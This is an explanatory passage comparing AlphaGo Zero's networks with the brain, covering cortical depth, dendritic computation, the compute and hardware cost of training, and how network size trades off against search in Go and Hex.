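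The rule gives a maximum, but fast recognition seems to take far fewer steps. Liao and Poggio count about half a dozen areas in the ventral stream, the visual pathway that identifies objects. Activity takes roughly 10 milliseconds to travel from one area to the next. Useful information about an image reaches the inferior temporal cortex, at the end of the pathway, about 100 milliseconds after the image appears. If each area counts as one layer, the smaller AlphaGo Zero network is six or seven times as deep as this pathway, and the larger one is 13 times.

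But a signal may pass through several neurons within each area. Suzuki, Pennartz and Aru (2023), in *How deep is the brain?*, describe a common route through the cortex's layers of cells, from a middle layer to the upper layers and then to the deep ones. Three steps in each of the ventral stream's four main cortical areas would make 12, not counting those in the eye and the thalamus, a relay station beneath the cortex. At 3 milliseconds per step, at most about 33 steps fit into 100 milliseconds, which is slightly less than the depth of the smaller AlphaGo Zero network.

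Researchers can also compare depth by finding the network layer whose activity best predicts that of real neurons. *Deep Neural Networks Explain Spiking Activity in Auditory Cortex* describes such a test on squirrel monkeys, using networks trained to recognise speech. In networks that received the raw sound wave, the best predictions came from the sixth or seventh convolutional layer. In networks that received sound already separated by frequency, they came from about the third layer. The ear does some of this separation, so the apparent depth of the auditory cortex depends on whether the count includes the ear's processing.

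### The shallow brain hypothesis

Suzuki and colleagues question whether the sequence of cortical areas is the brain's main route from perception to action. They point out that every cortical area, from the earliest visual area to the frontal lobe, has direct connections with structures beneath the cortex, some of which control movement or help to select actions. An early area can therefore influence behaviour without sending its results through all the later ones, so for the movement centres the whole cortex is "essentially one giant layer".

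Eye movements illustrate the idea. In the traditional account, signals travel from the primary visual cortex to the parietal cortex and then to the frontal eye field. But all three areas also send signals to the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure that helps direct the eyes, and exchange signals with the thalamus. Suzuki and colleagues also cite recordings in which areas at different levels responded to a briefly shown image at almost the same time. This would be hard to explain if each area had to wait for the one before it.

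The hypothesis also allows for deep processing. Suzuki and colleagues think the cortex builds up abstract features from one area to the next, while the fast, shallow routes run alongside this slower process. The cortex would be needed to learn a new response, and the shallow routes could take over once it was learned. The anatomy is good evidence that the shallow routes exist, but it does not show how much skilled behaviour depends on them.

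In 2026 Lee, Baracco, Pennartz, Suzuki and Mejias published a computer simulation that combined the two kinds of route. Mendes reports in *Researchers simulate novel brain architecture for fast and flexible decision* that the fast route could guide simple decisions linking a stimulus to a response, but more complex tasks relied on the deep cortical network. The simulation shows that this division of labour can work, but not that the brain uses it. Choosing a move in an unfamiliar Go position is closer to the complex tasks, so the fast routes may matter less for Go than for eye movements.

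In the brain, an early visual area has a separate connection to the movement centres. AlphaGo Zero's shortcuts have a partly similar effect, because they can carry the result of an early block to the heads with little change. But the heads take their input only from the end of the network, so no early layer has a separate connection to the output.

### Using the same neurons repeatedly

A computation in the brain can take many more steps than the number of brain areas involved, because the brain is recurrent, meaning that signals can return to neurons they have already passed through. Each visual area has connections among its own neurons and receives feedback from later areas. AlphaGo Zero's network has no such loops, so each layer runs only once per evaluation.

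Liao and Poggio found an exact relationship between the two designs. Consider a recurrent network with a single layer, whose activity at step t is

h(t) = h(t − 1) + K(h(t − 1))

where K is the same operation at every step. This is the formula for a residual block, with K in place of F. Running the recurrent network for ten steps therefore gives the same result as passing a signal through ten residual blocks, as long as all ten blocks share one set of weights. One design is deep in layers and the other in time.

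Each block in a normal residual network has its own weights. Liao and Poggio tested how much performance depends on this using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour pictures in ten categories. Networks kept most of their accuracy when their blocks shared weights. A recurrent network with two interacting groups of units, shared weights and fewer parameters did better than two ordinary residual networks. This kind of network also became steadily more accurate as the number of steps it ran before giving an answer increased from two to three, five and ten. Liao and Poggio estimate that one step corresponds to 20 to 50 milliseconds in the brain, so ten steps would take 200 to 500 milliseconds.

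They also suggest that very deep networks work well because they imitate recurrent computations like those in the visual cortex. This remains a conjecture. CIFAR-10 is a fairly easy test, and the recurrent networks performed well only when batch normalisation used separate statistics for each step, so the steps were not quite identical. The results also do not show whether a recurrent network could play Go as well as AlphaGo Zero.

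If all 39 residual blocks in the larger AlphaGo Zero network shared their weights, they would have 1.2 million weights instead of 46 million, but the depth and the number of multiplications would stay the same. Depth is therefore a poor measure of how much a network has stored. The brain also has no single fixed depth to compare with the network's 79 layers, because its depth, counted in sequential steps, depends on how long it works on a problem.

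### A single neuron as a deep network

The layer count also treats a neuron as equivalent to a unit. But a neuron receives most of its signals on dendrites, branching fibres that can process them before they reach the cell body. Beniaguev, Segev and London (2020), in *Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks*, tried to measure the difference by finding how large an artificial network must be to imitate one neuron.

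The researchers used a detailed computer simulation of a neuron, not recordings from a living cell. It simulated a pyramidal neuron, a common type of cortical cell, from layer 5 of a rat's cortex. They fed the simulation random patterns of incoming pulses and recorded its voltage and output pulses. They then trained artificial networks to predict these from the same input, one millisecond at a time. The network that fit well had seven layers with 128 channels each and applied its filters across time, much as AlphaGo Zero applies its filters across the board.

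This network accounted for 94.6% of the variation in the neuron's voltage. It scored 0.991 for predicting the timing of the output pulses, on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 means that it gave every millisecond with a pulse a higher probability than every millisecond without one. The final version of the study appeared in *Neuron* in 2021. Suzuki and colleagues summarise the result as a network of five to eight layers.

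Beniaguev and colleagues repeated the exercise with simpler targets to find out where the complexity came from:

| Simulated target | Network that gave a good fit |
|---|---|
| Simplified neuron that only adds up its inputs and fires at a threshold | One hidden unit |
| One dendritic branch with nine synapses, including NMDA receptors | One hidden layer of 4 units |
| Full neuron without NMDA receptors | One hidden layer of 128 units |
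| Full neuron with NMDA receptors | Seven layers of 128 channels |

NMDA receptors are proteins at synapses that let more current through when the surrounding part of the dendrite is already active. The effect of one synapse therefore depends on activity at neighbouring synapses, which a weighted sum cannot reproduce. When these receptors were removed from the simulation, one layer was enough instead of seven.

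If each of the six stages in the ventral stream contained one such neuron in series, and each neuron counted as five to eight layers, the pathway would be 30 to 48 layers deep, close to the depth of the smaller AlphaGo Zero network. Each neuron would also count as 7 × 128 = 896 units, so a simple count of neurons would greatly understate the brain's advantage in size.

There are good reasons not to take these figures literally. Beniaguev and colleagues call their measure an upper bound, since a smaller network that their training did not find might do equally well. *Parallel functional architectures within a single dendritic tree*, a 2023 study, notes that the Beniaguev group's results barely improved beyond four layers. The required depth also depends on which aspect of the neuron's behaviour the network must reproduce. *Dendrites and Efficiency*, a review of research on dendrites, describes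 earlier work by Poirazi and Mel, who needed only a two-layer network to predict a pyramidal neuron's average firing rate. The extra layers matter only if the brain uses millisecond-scale timing.

A more basic objection is that something can be difficult to imitate without computing anything useful. Predicting the exact path of a falling leaf might also require a large network, but that wouldn't make the leaf a powerful computer. The input in this experiment was random, and Beniaguev and colleagues themselves call it "meaningless". As a better test, they suggest checking whether a neuron can be made to perform a task such as classifying handwritten digits. Success would show that some of the neuron's complexity can be used for useful work.

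The number of weights is an even less reliable guide. The seven-layer network has 9.2 million, 40% as many as the smaller AlphaGo Zero network. A version trained for the 2023 study had only four layers of 40 filters each, but 31 million weights. Nearly all of them were in the first layer, where every filter covered 350 milliseconds of activity at 2,200 synapses, so the total mostly reflects how the researchers represented the input. Beniaguev and colleagues also point out that learning in a real neuron would change only the weights that stand for its synapses and leave the deeper layers fixed. Those layers represent how the neuron works and would not store anything a person had learned.

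Later work suggests that human neurons are harder for artificial networks to imitate than rat neurons. *Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons*, a 2025 review, compares simulated neurons from the upper layers of the human and rat cortex. Networks with 128 units per layer predicted the human neuron less accurately than the rat neuron at every depth tested. The review attributes this to the human neuron's larger, more complex dendrites and to its NMDA receptors, which respond more steeply to voltage. The result strengthens the case that a neuron is more complicated than a unit, but it relies on the same kind of measurement and is open to the same objection.

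The result also should not be applied to the whole brain, although Nautilus' *Why AI Lags Behind the Human Brain in Computational Power* (2021) suggests thinking of many of the brain's neurons as deep networks. The original study modelled cortical pyramidal neurons with large numbers of synapses, while most of the brain's neurons are granule cells with only a few.

### Search and deliberation

Neither AlphaGo Zero nor a human player normally has to choose a move in a single pass. During self-play, AlphaGo Zero ran 1,600 simulations per move in about 0.4 seconds and evaluated positions in batches of eight, which makes 200 batches. The longest route through the smaller network has 42 layers, so running the batches one after another would form a chain of 200 × 42 = 8,400 layers. If four processors each handled a batch at the same time, the chain would still be about 2,100 layers long. At least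 some of these steps have to run in sequence, because the results of earlier simulations determine which positions the program examines next.

A player who thinks for a minute likewise has time for about 20,000 neural steps of 3 milliseconds each, compared with the hundred available for a quick reaction. The player spends much of that time imagining sequences of moves and replies. AlphaGo Zero stores its tree of these sequences in ordinary computer memory, outside the network, while a human player has to keep track of them with the same brain that judges the positions.

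## What a larger network costs to run and to train

Each connection in a network requires one multiplication and one addition every time the computer evaluates a position. The larger AlphaGo Zero network has 16.6 billion connections, so one evaluation takes about 33 billion FLOP. A consumer graphics card can do that in a few thousandths of a second. Training took a lot of computation because AlphaGo Zero ran about 1,600 evaluations for every self-play move and played millions of games.

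### The cost of a convolutional layer

The number of operations in a convolutional layer is

FLOP = 2 × P × K² × C_in × C_out

where P is the number of board points, K² is the number of points under the filter, C_in is the number of channels the layer takes in and C_out is the number it produces. Each unit has K² × C_in inputs, each input takes two FLOP, and the layer has P × C_out units. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from a research institute that collects data on AI systems, gives the same formula. It also gives a rule that works for most other kinds of layer: one forward pass takes about twice as many FLOP as the network has connections.

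A layer in one of AlphaGo Zero's residual blocks has 361 board points, 3×3 filters and 256 channels in and out:

2 × 361 × 9 × 256 × 256 = 425,852,928 FLOP

| Part of the network | Smaller network, billion FLOP | Larger network, billion FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Residual blocks | 38 × 0.426 = 16.18 | 78 × 0.426 = 33.22 |
| Policy and value heads | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| Total per evaluation | 16.2 | 33.2 |

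The totals leave out the rectifiers and batch normalisation, which add a few operations per unit to the 4,608 in its weighted sum. Like the connection counts, the totals include the zeros used as padding around the board.

In most layers C_in and C_out both equal the network's width, so the computation grows with the square of the width. Doubling the width quadruples the computation, because the layer has twice as many filters and each filter covers twice as many channels.

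| Change to the network | Units | Weights | FLOP per evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as many layers | ×2 | ×2 | ×2 |
| Twice as many channels in every layer | ×2 | ×4 | ×4 |
| A board with twice as many points | ×2 | ×1 | ×2 |

Four times the compute per evaluation therefore allows either twice the width or four times the depth. Programmers who wanted to reproduce AlphaGo Zero used the same relationship to shrink it. In *Zero performance*, a discussion on a mailing list for Go programmers, Pascutto (2017) asked how long a group of volunteers would need to reproduce it. Álvaro Begué replied that they could start with 20 blocks of 128 channels, which would cut the compute by a factor of about eight. Halving the depth of the larger network cuts it by a factor of two, and halving the width cuts it by a further factor of four.

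By the same formula, each weight in a convolution adds 722 FLOP per evaluation on a Go board, because the network uses it at all 361 points. This is true whether the designer adds the weight in a new layer or in a wider one. On a chessboard, which has 64 squares, each weight adds 128 FLOP. If AlphaZero's chess network has the same layers as the smaller AlphaGo Zero network, one evaluation takes about 2.9 billion FLOP, less than a fifth of the computation needed in Go.

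### Dense and sparse wiring

Each unit in a convolutional layer takes input from every channel, but at only nine points on the board. Going from 256 to 512 channels therefore doubles both the number of units and the number of inputs to each unit.

The brain's wiring is much sparser, with about 7,000 synapses per neuron in the neocortex. If a brain had twice as many neurons and each still had 7,000 synapses, the total number of synapses would double, not quadruple.

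The difference becomes very large at the scale of the brain. A network with 86 billion units spread over 39 convolutional layers on a Go board would have 6.1 million channels per layer and 55 million inputs per unit, for a total of 4.7 × 10¹⁸ connections. If each unit had 7,000 inputs instead, the network would have only 6 × 10¹⁴ connections, and an evaluation would take about one eight-thousandth as many operations.

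AlphaGo Zero's designers still had good reason to use dense layers. Computing a dense layer means multiplying large, regular tables of numbers, which suits the available chips. *A Domain-Specific Supercomputer for Training Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes how Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips designed for neural networks, do most of their arithmetic in two-dimensional arrays of circuits. A chip running a network with sparse, irregular connections would have to store a list of those connections and fetch values from scattered places in memory. Removing 90% of the connections in an irregular pattern might therefore save much less than 90% of the computing time.

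### From one evaluation to one move

With one evaluation for each of the 1,600 simulations, a self-play move by the smaller network takes

1,600 × 16.2 billion = 2.6 × 10¹³ FLOP per move

The hardware took about 0.4 seconds per move and performed 4,000 evaluations per second, or 6.5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second. The larger network needed 5.3 × 10¹³ FLOP per move.

These figures are slightly too high, because some simulations need no new evaluation. When a simulation reaches the end of a game, the program scores the position by the rules of Go. Silver and colleagues also gave the larger version a transposition table, which recognises positions the search has already reached through a different order of moves.

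Pascutto independently measured how long the larger network takes to run. He rebuilt it from the published description and ran it on a GTX 1080 Ti, a fast consumer graphics card of the time. The card took 93 seconds to evaluate 2,000 batches of eight positions, a rate of 5.7 × 10¹² FLOP per second. A search needs 200 such batches, so a move would take 9.3 seconds, 23 times as long as DeepMind reported. He calculated that his card would need about 1,700 years to play the 29 million games of the 40-day run.

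### From one move to a training run

The compute for self-play is the number of games multiplied by the moves per game, the simulations per move and the FLOP per evaluation. Silver and colleagues report all of these, or enough to calculate them, except the average game length, for which the table below uses Pascutto's assumption of 200 moves.

| | 3-day run, smaller network | 40-day run, larger network |
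|---|---|---|
| Self-play games | 4.9 million | 29 million |
| Moves, at 200 per game | 0.98 billion | 5.8 billion |
| FLOP per move | 2.6 × 10¹³ | 5.3 × 10¹³ |
| Self-play, total FLOP | 2.5 × 10²² | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| Test games, total FLOP | 1.5 × 10²¹ | 1.3 × 10²² |
| Weight updates, total FLOP | 7.0 × 10¹⁹ | 6.3 × 10²⁰ |

The totals for self-play and test games change in proportion to the assumed number of moves per game. With 150 to 250 moves, self-play in the 40-day run would take between 2.3 and 3.9 × 10²³ FLOP. The true average must be below 722 moves, the limit at which AlphaGo Zero stopped a game. The program resigned clearly lost positions in 90% of its games, which shortened them.

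Updating the weights accounts for very little of the total computation. In the 3-day run, the computers made 700,000 updates, each using 2,048 positions, or 1.4 billion in all. Epoch AI estimates that learning from one example takes about three times as much computation as evaluating it. After the forward pass, which evaluates the example, the computer calculates how the error depends on each weight and on each layer's inputs, and each calculation takes about as many operations as the forward pass. The updates therefore took 1.4 billion × 3 × 16.2 billion = 7.0 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, about 0.3% of the computation used for self-play. In the 40-day run, the figure was about 0.2%.

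AlphaGo Zero has to produce its own training examples, which takes far more computation than training on them. Each position in a self-play game takes 1,600 network evaluations because the program searches before it moves. In the 3-day run, training used each position about 1.5 times on average. Each use took as much computation as three evaluations, for a total of between four and five per position.

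Neumann and Gros (2022), in *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model*, trained much smaller AlphaZero networks on two simpler board games, Connect Four and Pentago. They left weight updates out of their compute totals because their programs made about 2,000 forward passes for every backward pass.

Testing new networks took about 20 times as much compute as the training updates. After every 1,000 updates, AlphaGo Zero's new network played 400 games against the best network so far and replaced it only if it won more than 55% of them. The 3-day run included 700 of these tests, or 280,000 games, which added almost 6% to the compute used for self-play. AlphaZero dropped the tests and always used its latest network to generate games.

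Published estimates roughly agree with these totals. OpenAI's *AI and compute* (2018) found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew more than 300,000-fold between AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and AlphaGo Zero. It puts AlexNet at 0.0054 to 0.0058 petaflop/s-days. One petaflop/s-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. Multiplying by 300,000 gives 1.4 to 1.5 × 10²³ operations for AlphaGo Zero, about half the total calculated here for the 40-day run. OpenAI aimed to be correct within a factor of two or three. It does not show its calculation for AlphaGo Zero, so the cause of the difference is unclear.

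The 40-day total also fits *Tracking large-scale AI models*, a survey for Epoch AI. Rahman, Owen and You (2024) found that AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero were the first models trained with more than 10²³ FLOP, over ten times as much as any earlier model. By the calculation above, only the 40-day version of AlphaGo Zero exceeds 10²³ FLOP. Epoch AI claims accuracy only within a factor of three, even for the estimates it labels "Confident".

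A comparison with image recognition shows how much compute self-play takes. One of OpenAI's examples is a residual network that needs 23 billion FLOP to process a picture, which is more than the smaller AlphaGo Zero network needs to process a position and less than the larger one needs. Training the image network took about 10¹⁹ FLOP, while the 40-day AlphaGo Zero run took about 30,000 times as much. The image network went through 1.2 million pictures labelled by people 128 times. AlphaGo Zero had to produce its own examples by playing billions of moves, with a search before each one.

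### The hardware of each version

The programs used different amounts of hardware for training and for playing, and accounts of them sometimes confuse the two. The table below gives the hardware used for playing. Its Elo ratings come from a tournament run by Silver and colleagues, which allowed five seconds per move and did not include AlphaZero.

| Program | Hardware during play | Elo rating |
|---|---|---|
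| AlphaGo Fan | 176 graphics processors (GPUs) in many machines | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee | 48 TPUs in many machines | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4 TPUs in one machine | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero, larger network | 4 TPUs in one machine | 5,185 |
| AlphaZero | 4 first-generation TPUs and 44 processor cores in one machine | – |

The drop from 176 GPUs to 48 TPUs does not measure the change in compute, because the two kinds of chip have different speeds. But AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero used one-twelfth as many TPUs as AlphaGo Lee and played far better. DeepMind (2017) attributed the efficiency gains first to better hardware and more recently to better algorithms.

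Training can also replace some of the computation done during play. Without search, the larger AlphaGo Zero network had a rating of 3,055, only 89 points below AlphaGo Fan's. It chose each move with a single evaluation of 33 billion FLOP, while AlphaGo Fan searched for five seconds on 176 GPUs.

AlphaGo Zero's training used 64 GPUs to update the network's weights. Silver and colleagues do not say how many machines played the training games. *How much did AlphaGo Zero cost?* (2018), a blog post, calculated that one machine taking 0.4 seconds per move could make 648,000 moves in three days. At an average of 211 moves per game, that is about 3,000 games, so playing all 4.9 million would have required about 1,595 machines running at once. If each had four TPUs, like the machine that played AlphaGo Zero's matches, the total would be 6,380 TPUs.

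AlphaZero's published hardware makes this number plausible. According to the AlphaZero preprint by Silver and colleagues, 5,000 first-generation TPUs generated the self-play games and 64 second-generation TPUs trained the networks. (VentureBeat gives 16 second-generation TPUs.) This division suits the chips, because Google built the first generation only to run trained networks and the second to train them as well. It also reflects the work, most of which is playing games.

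Using Google's 2018 rental price of $6.50 per TPU-hour, the blog post estimated that repeating the self-play would cost an outsider $3.0 million for the 3-day run and $35 million for the 40-day run. AI Impacts' *Interpreting AI compute trends* puts the cost of the computing at about $10 million, including experiments before the final run. It also cites Hassabis's statement that DeepMind trained the system on hardware costing up to $35 million. That figure matches the blog post's by coincidence, since it is the purchase price of machines that DeepMind also used for other projects.

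### Memory, bandwidth and latency

The number of operations sets a minimum time for a given computer. The actual time also depends on whether the computer has enough memory to hold the network, how fast it can move numbers between memory and the processor (its bandwidth), and how long one step must wait for the result of another (its latency).

Memory was a minor problem for running AlphaGo Zero. The larger network's weights take up only 186 megabytes, and Pascutto needed about 2 gigabytes to evaluate positions in batches of eight. Training in batches of 32 took 10.3 of his card's 11.2 gigabytes. During training, the computer has to keep the value of every unit in every layer for all 32 positions until the backward calculation has used it.

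A fast processor can be left waiting for data if memory bandwidth is too low. Convolutions need relatively little bandwidth, because the processor can fetch a weight once and use it at all 361 board points and for every position in the batch. With batches of eight positions, the larger network performs about 1,400 FLOP for every byte of weights it reads. If each board point had its own weights, it would perform only four, because the computer would have to read 361 times as much data.

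In practice, chips are idle much of the time. Epoch AI found that convolutional networks running on a single GPU reached 30% to 75% of the chip's theoretical speed. It expects lower figures for training on many chips, because data have to travel between them, and for networks too large to fit in one chip's memory. Memory access speed has also improved more slowly than arithmetic speed.

Latency matters because each layer needs the results of the one before. If the smaller network's batches run one after another, each move requires computing 8,400 layers in sequence, which leaves 48 microseconds per layer. Splitting each layer among several machines would shorten the arithmetic, but the machines would have to exchange results after every layer. At 100 microseconds per exchange, this would add 0.84 seconds to each move.

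Doubling a network's width quadruples the arithmetic but leaves the number of successive steps unchanged, so extra chips could in principle share the work. Doubling the depth only doubles the arithmetic, but it also doubles the number of steps that must run one after another, and extra chips cannot remove that delay.

Self-play avoids much of this problem because the games are independent. A thousand machines can play a thousand games without exchanging data until the games are over, though no single game finishes sooner. OpenAI cited AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero as the most visible public example of this kind of large-scale parallel training.

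### AlphaGo Zero with as many weights as the brain has synapses

The cost formula makes it possible to estimate what AlphaGo Zero would have cost at the scale of the brain. The calculation starts from the smaller network and the 3-day run, and makes these assumptions:

- The brain has 10¹⁴ synapses, the lower end of the usual range, and each counts as one weight.
- The network keeps its 39 convolutional layers and 3×3 filters and grows only in width.
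- Training still takes 4.9 million games of 200 moves, with 1,600 evaluations per move.
- The computer still performs 6.5 × 10¹³ FLOP per second and has enough memory and bandwidth.

The residual blocks have 22.4 million weights, so reaching 10¹⁴ requires 4.5 million times as many. Since weights rise with the square of the width, the network has to be about 2,100 times as wide, with about 540,000 channels instead of 256. The cost then follows in three steps:

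1. One evaluation takes 722 × 10¹⁴ = 7.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP.
2. One move takes 1,600 times as much, or 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP. At the original speed, this is about 20 days.
3. The training run has 980 million moves and takes 1.1 × 10²⁹ FLOP, about 370,000 times as much as the real 40-day run.

A single game would last about 11 years. On the original hardware, the 3-day run would take more than 36,000 years. To get back to 0.4 seconds per move, the computing speed would have to be 4.5 million times higher. That would take about 18 million TPUs, assuming each machine had four and none of them had to wait for data. At 32 bits each, the weights alone would fill 400 terabytes, or the memory of about 34,000 cards like Pascutto's.

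The widened network would still differ from the brain on other measures. It would have 7.6 billion units, less than a tenth of the brain's 86 billion neurons. But it would have 3.6 × 10¹⁶ connections, 36 to 360 times the usual estimates of the brain's synapses. Each unit would have almost five million inputs, compared with about 7,000 synapses for a neuron in the neocortex.

Matching synapses to connections instead of weights greatly reduces the compute required. A network with 10¹⁴ connections would be only about 110 times as wide as the original. It would take about 80 minutes per move, and training it would take 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a factor of 361 less. Using 10¹⁵ synapses would raise either result tenfold. Adding layers instead of channels would leave the FLOP unchanged, but a network with 10¹⁴ weights would then have about 170 million layers in series.

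The number of games is the least certain assumption. Neumann and Gros found that larger AlphaZero networks played better than smaller ones after training on the same number of positions, so a much wider network might need fewer games. But their largest networks had only 256 units in each hidden layer, and the two games they tested are far simpler than Go. Even if the widened network needed one-thousandth as many games, training it would take about 10²⁶ FLOP.

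## How network size is chosen within a compute budget

A board-game program can use its compute on a larger network or on more evaluations by a smaller one. If a network takes twice as much compute to evaluate, the program can run only half as many simulations in a fixed time per move, and play only half as many self-play games with a fixed amount of training compute.

At the speed of AlphaGo Zero's self-play machines, the smaller network can do about 20,000 evaluations in five seconds, but the larger one can do only 9,800. A network twice as wide as the smaller one could do about 5,000. The compute used for 4.9 million self-play games in AlphaGo Zero's 3-day run would have produced only 2.4 million with the larger network. A larger network is worthwhile only if its more accurate evaluations make up for the reduced search and training.

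### What extra search is worth

In 2016 Silver and colleagues measured the value of extra search by running AlphaGo Fan on different numbers of graphics processors (GPUs), giving each version two seconds per move. The versions with 64 or more GPUs ran on many machines and also had more CPUs.

| GPUs | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 2,738 |
| 4 | 2,850 |
| 8 | 2,890 |
| 64 | 2,937 |
| 112 | 3,079 |
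| 176 | 3,140 |
| 280 | 3,168 |

Going from one GPU to two added 557 points, while going from four to eight added only 40. If a network takes twice as much compute to run, the program loses about as much search as if it had half the GPUs. To make up for the lost search, the network would have to add only about 40 points through better judgement on eight GPUs, but more than 500 on two. Larger networks are therefore better suited to faster hardware.

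AlphaGo Zero was rated 3,055 without search and 5,185 with it, a much larger gap than any of these steps. By the Elo formula, a difference of 2,130 points means that the network alone would score about one point in 200,000 games against the full program, though nobody could play enough games to check this. Five seconds of search take nearly 10,000 times as much compute as one evaluation, or about 13 doublings. Each doubling therefore added about 160 points on average, though the first few probably added more than the last.

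*A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025) treats this gap as an early demonstration of how much a system can gain from using compute while it chooses an answer. It also notes that AlphaZero gained more from extra thinking time than conventional engines did.

### AlphaGo's test of different widths

DeepMind tested the trade-off when it designed the first AlphaGo. Silver and colleagues trained policy networks with 128, 192, 256 and 384 filters per layer on the same human games, then played each network against the 192-filter one that AlphaGo used in its match with Fan Hui. In one set of games, both sides played the move to which their network assigned the highest probability, and in the other, both used AlphaGo's search.

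| Filters per layer | FLOP per evaluation | Evaluation time | Expert moves predicted | Wins without search | Wins with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.3 billion | 2.8 ms | 54.6% | 36% | 53% |
| 192 | 2.8 billion | 4.8 ms | 55.4% | 50% | 50% |
| 256 | 4.9 billion | 7.1 ms | 55.9% | 67% | 55% |

The FLOP figures come from the formula for the compute used by convolutions, and the rest come from the 2016 paper. The paper's main text gives the policy network's evaluation time as 3 milliseconds, without explaining the difference. The network with 384 filters appears only in a graph of AlphaGo's win rate against the accuracy of its policy network at different stages of training. Silver and colleagues conclude from the graph that small gains in accuracy produced large gains in playing strength. By the same formula, the network with 384 filters would take 10.9 billion FLOP, almost four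 times as much as the match network.

Without search, the wider networks were clearly better. Predicting an extra 1.3% of expert moves raised the win rate from 36% to 67%, or about 220 Elo points. With search, the difference almost disappeared because the 128-filter network was fast enough to make up for its worse suggestions. The table gives no margins of error, so the remaining differences between win rates of 50%, 53% and 55% may not be real.

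Evaluation time also rose more slowly than the number of operations as the network got wider. The 256-filter network needed 3.8 times as many FLOP as the 128-filter network but took only 2.5 times as long. AlphaGo evaluated positions one at a time to get each answer quickly, which probably left part of the chip idle when the network was small.

Another test in the same series shows more clearly how slow evaluation weakens play. A Go position is equivalent to its rotations and reflections, so a program can run the network on all eight versions and average the outputs. This raised the 256-filter network's accuracy from 55.9% to 57.0% and its win rate without search from 67% to 69%. But each evaluation took eight times as long, and the win rate with search fell from 55% to 5%. With search, averaging two versions gave a win rate of 38%, and averaging four gave 14%.

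The choice of inputs mattered more than width. Silver and colleagues gave the 192-filter network only 4 of its 48 input grids, which show where the stones are and leave out the hand-made features. An evaluation still took 4.8 milliseconds, but the win rate with search fell to 15%.

A policy network that plays better on its own may be less useful in a search. After further training by self-play, AlphaGo's policy network won more than 80% of games against the earlier version, which was trained only on human moves. But AlphaGo played better when its search used the earlier version. Silver and colleagues suggest this is because people consider a variety of promising moves, while self-play training concentrates on the single best one.

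For the match with Lee Sedol, DeepMind increased the networks' width to 256 filters and replaced the GPUs with TPUs, which evaluated the networks faster. Silver and colleagues do not say that the faster chips were the reason for the larger networks, but faster evaluation reduces how much search the program loses by using a wider network.

### Residual blocks and a single network

DeepMind next compared network designs instead of widths. Silver and colleagues trained four kinds of network on the same 2 million self-play games, taken from an earlier AlphaGo Zero run. Each design used either plain convolutional layers, as in AlphaGo Lee, or residual blocks. The move probabilities and the estimate of the winner came either from two separate networks or from one network with two heads. Each version then played using AlphaGo Zero's search, with five seconds per move. The sizes below are calculated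 for 256 channels and AlphaGo Zero's 17 input grids.

| Design | Convolutional layers | Weights | FLOP per position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two plain networks (AlphaGo Lee) | 12 each | 13 million | 9.4 billion |
| One plain network | 12 | 7 million | 4.7 billion |
| Two residual networks | 39 each | 45 million | 32.4 billion |
| One residual network (AlphaGo Zero) | 39 | 23 million | 16.2 billion |

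Residual networks improved the program by more than 600 Elo points, even though they needed over three times as much compute per position, which cut the amount of search to less than a third. This is good evidence that AlphaGo Lee's networks were smaller than the best size for this hardware. It does not show how much of the gain came from size, because the residual networks were deeper and had shortcuts that made them easier to train.

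Merging the two networks added about another 600 points while halving both the number of weights and the compute. Silver and colleagues attribute this gain partly to the reduced compute, but mainly to one network having to learn features useful for both tasks, which made it less likely to fit accidental details of the training games. The merged network predicted moves slightly less accurately but predicted the winner more accurately.

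The network's design mattered at least as much as its size. The AlphaGo Lee design had about 60% as many weights as the one AlphaGo Zero used, and was roughly 1,200 points weaker with the same training games and thinking time.

### Why the two AlphaGo Zero runs do not isolate size

The larger AlphaGo Zero run differed from the smaller one in more than network size, so its success does not isolate the effect of size. The larger network trained for 40 days instead of 3, with about 12 times as much compute. DeepMind also retuned its search settings, using the network from the smaller run, and added a transposition table. The match results are not directly comparable either, since the smaller version played AlphaGo Lee and the larger one played the much stronger AlphaGo Master.

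The two networks differed little in how well they predicted human games. The larger one predicted professionals' moves correctly in 51.3% of positions and the smaller one in 49.0%, but the larger one's error in predicting the winner was slightly higher, at 0.180 against 0.177. A fair test of size would have given the smaller network the same compute as the larger one, enough for about 59 million games. DeepMind did not publish such a test, so the best evidence comes from researchers who trained many small networks on simpler games.

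### Measuring the best size in simpler games

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, trained about 200 AlphaZero networks to play Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. Hex can be played on a board of any size, so Jones could vary both the network and the difficulty of the game. The boards ranged from 3×3 to 9×9, and the networks from one layer with a single unit to eight layers of 1,024 units. Jones saved 2,800 versions of the networks at different stages of training and ran about 700 million matches between them. Jones set the top of the rating scale using an existing program that plays perfectly on these boards.

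Each network improved and then levelled off. Larger networks levelled off at a higher rating but needed more compute to get there, so the best network size depended on the compute available. With the best size chosen for each budget, ten times as much training compute added about 500 Elo points, until play was close to perfect.

This works out at 150 points per doubling, so a program with twice its opponent's compute should win about 70% of games. Jones rounds this to two-thirds and points out that the same result comes from a very simple game in which two players draw random numbers and the highest number wins. A player who draws twice as many numbers wins two-thirds of the time. More compute may simply give a program more strategies to choose from, although Jones says the match could be a coincidence.

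The compute needed for perfect play rose sevenfold each time the board grew by one row and one column. If that continued, ten more rows and columns would multiply it by about 280 million. Jones also found that training and search could replace each other. On the 9×9 board, a program trained with ten times as much compute needed about one-fifteenth as much during play to reach the same rating, until the search was down to a single position.

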